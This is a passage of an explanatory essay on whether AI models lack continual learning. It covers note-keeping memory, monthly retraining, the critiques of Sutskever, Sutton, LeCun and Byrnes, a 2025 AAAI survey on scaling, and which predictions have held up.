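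A model may not need to change its parameters if it can keep notes. Some models have context windows that already hold a million tokens, or about 750,000 words. Someone who reads and hears 25,000 words a day would take a month to fill that window. Once it was full, the model could write down what mattered and read its notes at the start of the next task.

*When Memories Get Good*, a LessWrong post, suggests training models to do this well. A model would earn rewards when its notes helped it later and lose some when they were too long. The author hadn't tried it, and warned that the notes might become too dense for people to read. *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026) describes a simpler system that saves earlier questions and answers in medium-term and long-term stores. In a test of 310 requests, it found a usable saved answer for 47.7 per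 cent. Reusing an old answer saves computation, but it isn't the same as learning from it.

Notes work well for facts and instructions, but less well for skills. Patel has compared the problem to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. No student would learn to play that way, however good the notes were. But unlike playing the saxophone, much office work consists of things people can write down, and a model that is already a skilled programmer may only need notes on how a particular company does things.

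Companies could also retrain a model every month on records of its successful work. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* accepts that this might produce very powerful coding agents, but argues that it isn't continual learning. The company training the model decides what goes into the next version, so a model working for a small firm wouldn't learn by the afternoon from a mistake it made that morning.

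### What four of the critics think is missing

Sutskever thinks the most basic problem is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He described asking a model to fix a bug, which it does, but it introduces a second one. When he points out the second bug, it brings back the first. He compared such models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well, and most people would expect this student to have the better career.

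He suspects that developers make the problem worse by choosing training tasks that resemble the tests they want to do well on, so scores rise faster than usefulness. He expected current methods to go some distance and then "peter out", and thought a machine that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. He added that models would keep improving without the missing ingredient. According to The Decoder (2025), he later repeated that scaling would not stall, though "something important" would still be missing.

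Sutskever said he had ideas about what the missing principle was but couldn't discuss them, so nobody outside his company, SSI, can judge them. SSI had raised $3 billion to pursue a different approach from its rivals, so he has a financial interest in the view that the rivals' approach is incomplete. He also allowed that neurons might do more computation than people think, which would make hardware part of the problem.

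Sutton objects that language models learn from the wrong source. In September 2025 he told Patel that they learn what a person would say, whereas an animal learns what will happen when it acts. In his view, a model that only predicts text has no goal in the world, and nothing that happens there can prove it wrong. He also called the damage that new training does to old skills a failure of generalization, and said that nothing in gradient descent makes a network generalize well.

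Reinforcement learning partly answers this criticism, because a model trained to make a program run has a goal and gets feedback on whether it succeeded. But this training happens before release, on tasks the developers chose. Sutton wants a machine that learns from its own experience for as long as it operates. No leading language model keeps updating its parameters in this way.

LeCun thinks the missing part is a model of the physical world. Nobody can predict every detail of a video, such as exactly how each leaf will move, so he wants machines to predict a simplified description of what happens next. At Meta, he and colleagues trained a system called V-JEPA 2 on over a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of recordings from robots. It could then guide robot arms to pick up and move objects in laboratories it had no recordings from. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found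 AMI Labs, a company developing this approach.

V-JEPA 2 is a transformer and learns by backpropagation. LeCun has mainly changed what the network predicts and what it learns from. Someone like Amodei could call these changes another kind of data and another goal for the same basic algorithms, so LeCun's success would not clearly refute the claim that the algorithms are known.

The most precise argument is in Byrnes's *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (March 2026). He argues that a model can't acquire what he considers people's main advantage, the ability to work out unfamiliar things over weeks and months, by imitating people. For example, a model trained on everything a chess beginner did in her first year can't imitate her tenth year without knowing what she will have discovered by then, and the only practical way to find out is to do the learning. A fixed network that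 has copied her first-year habits doesn't contain those discoveries.

A program could keep collecting a model's experience and training the model on it. Byrnes replied in the comments on *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that if this worked, the continual learning would come from the program, not from imitation. Others have tried to get around his argument by training networks on complete records of another program learning. In 2022 a DeepMind team found that such a network could improve at new tasks without changing its parameters. But the tasks were simple games, and nobody has shown that this works for anything like learning a profession.

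Byrnes asked readers not to conclude from his post that language models are stupid or can never lead to superintelligence. He is quite confident that building a machine that can invent science at the level of the mathematician John von Neumann requires important new ideas, but he is less sure that building one that passes an easier test of general ability does. His claim is narrower than the ones critics of language models often make, and it is harder to refute with exam scores.

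### What researchers said in a survey

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey that asked how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. Of the 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely. In *Beyond big models*, Francesca Rossi, a former AAAI president, told Brodsky that some models could solve mathematics olympiad problems and still fail at simple arithmetic. She favours combining neural networks with explicit rules of reasoning.

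The survey shows that doubt about scaling is common among researchers, though people who chose to answer may differ from those who didn't. The question also didn't define "current approaches", so someone who took it to mean language models that only predict text could answer "unlikely" and still expect reinforcement learning to be enough. The respondents answered before most of the progress in reasoning models, so some may have changed their minds.

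### The reply, and the predictions so far

The best reply from 2026 is still Amodei's claim that broader reinforcement learning and long contexts will probably be enough. If he is right, a machine could do the full range of intellectual work without learning the way people do.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel disputes a similar and common argument, that companies are slow to use AI because new technology always takes time to spread. He quotes Byrnes's question about how skilled immigrants fit into an economy at once. They learn what they need after they arrive, and Patel thinks companies would adopt AI models just as quickly if the models could do the same. This is decent evidence that models lacked something in 2025, but it doesn't show whether they needed a new algorithm, more training or better notes.

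LeCun has made at least one clear prediction that failed. In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Within about a year, language models were answering such questions correctly. He underestimated how much a network can infer about the physical world from text, which is a reason to be careful with similar claims about what text can't teach.

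Other predictions have held up so far. In June 2025 Patel expected the lack of continual learning to hold models back for years, and Demis Hassabis still listed the problem as unsolved in April 2026. Sutskever was right that scores would keep rising, as they have on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3. His claim that something important would still be missing is harder to check, because he hasn't said what it is. A fair test would be to give a released model an unfamiliar job for six months and compare its progress with a new employee's.
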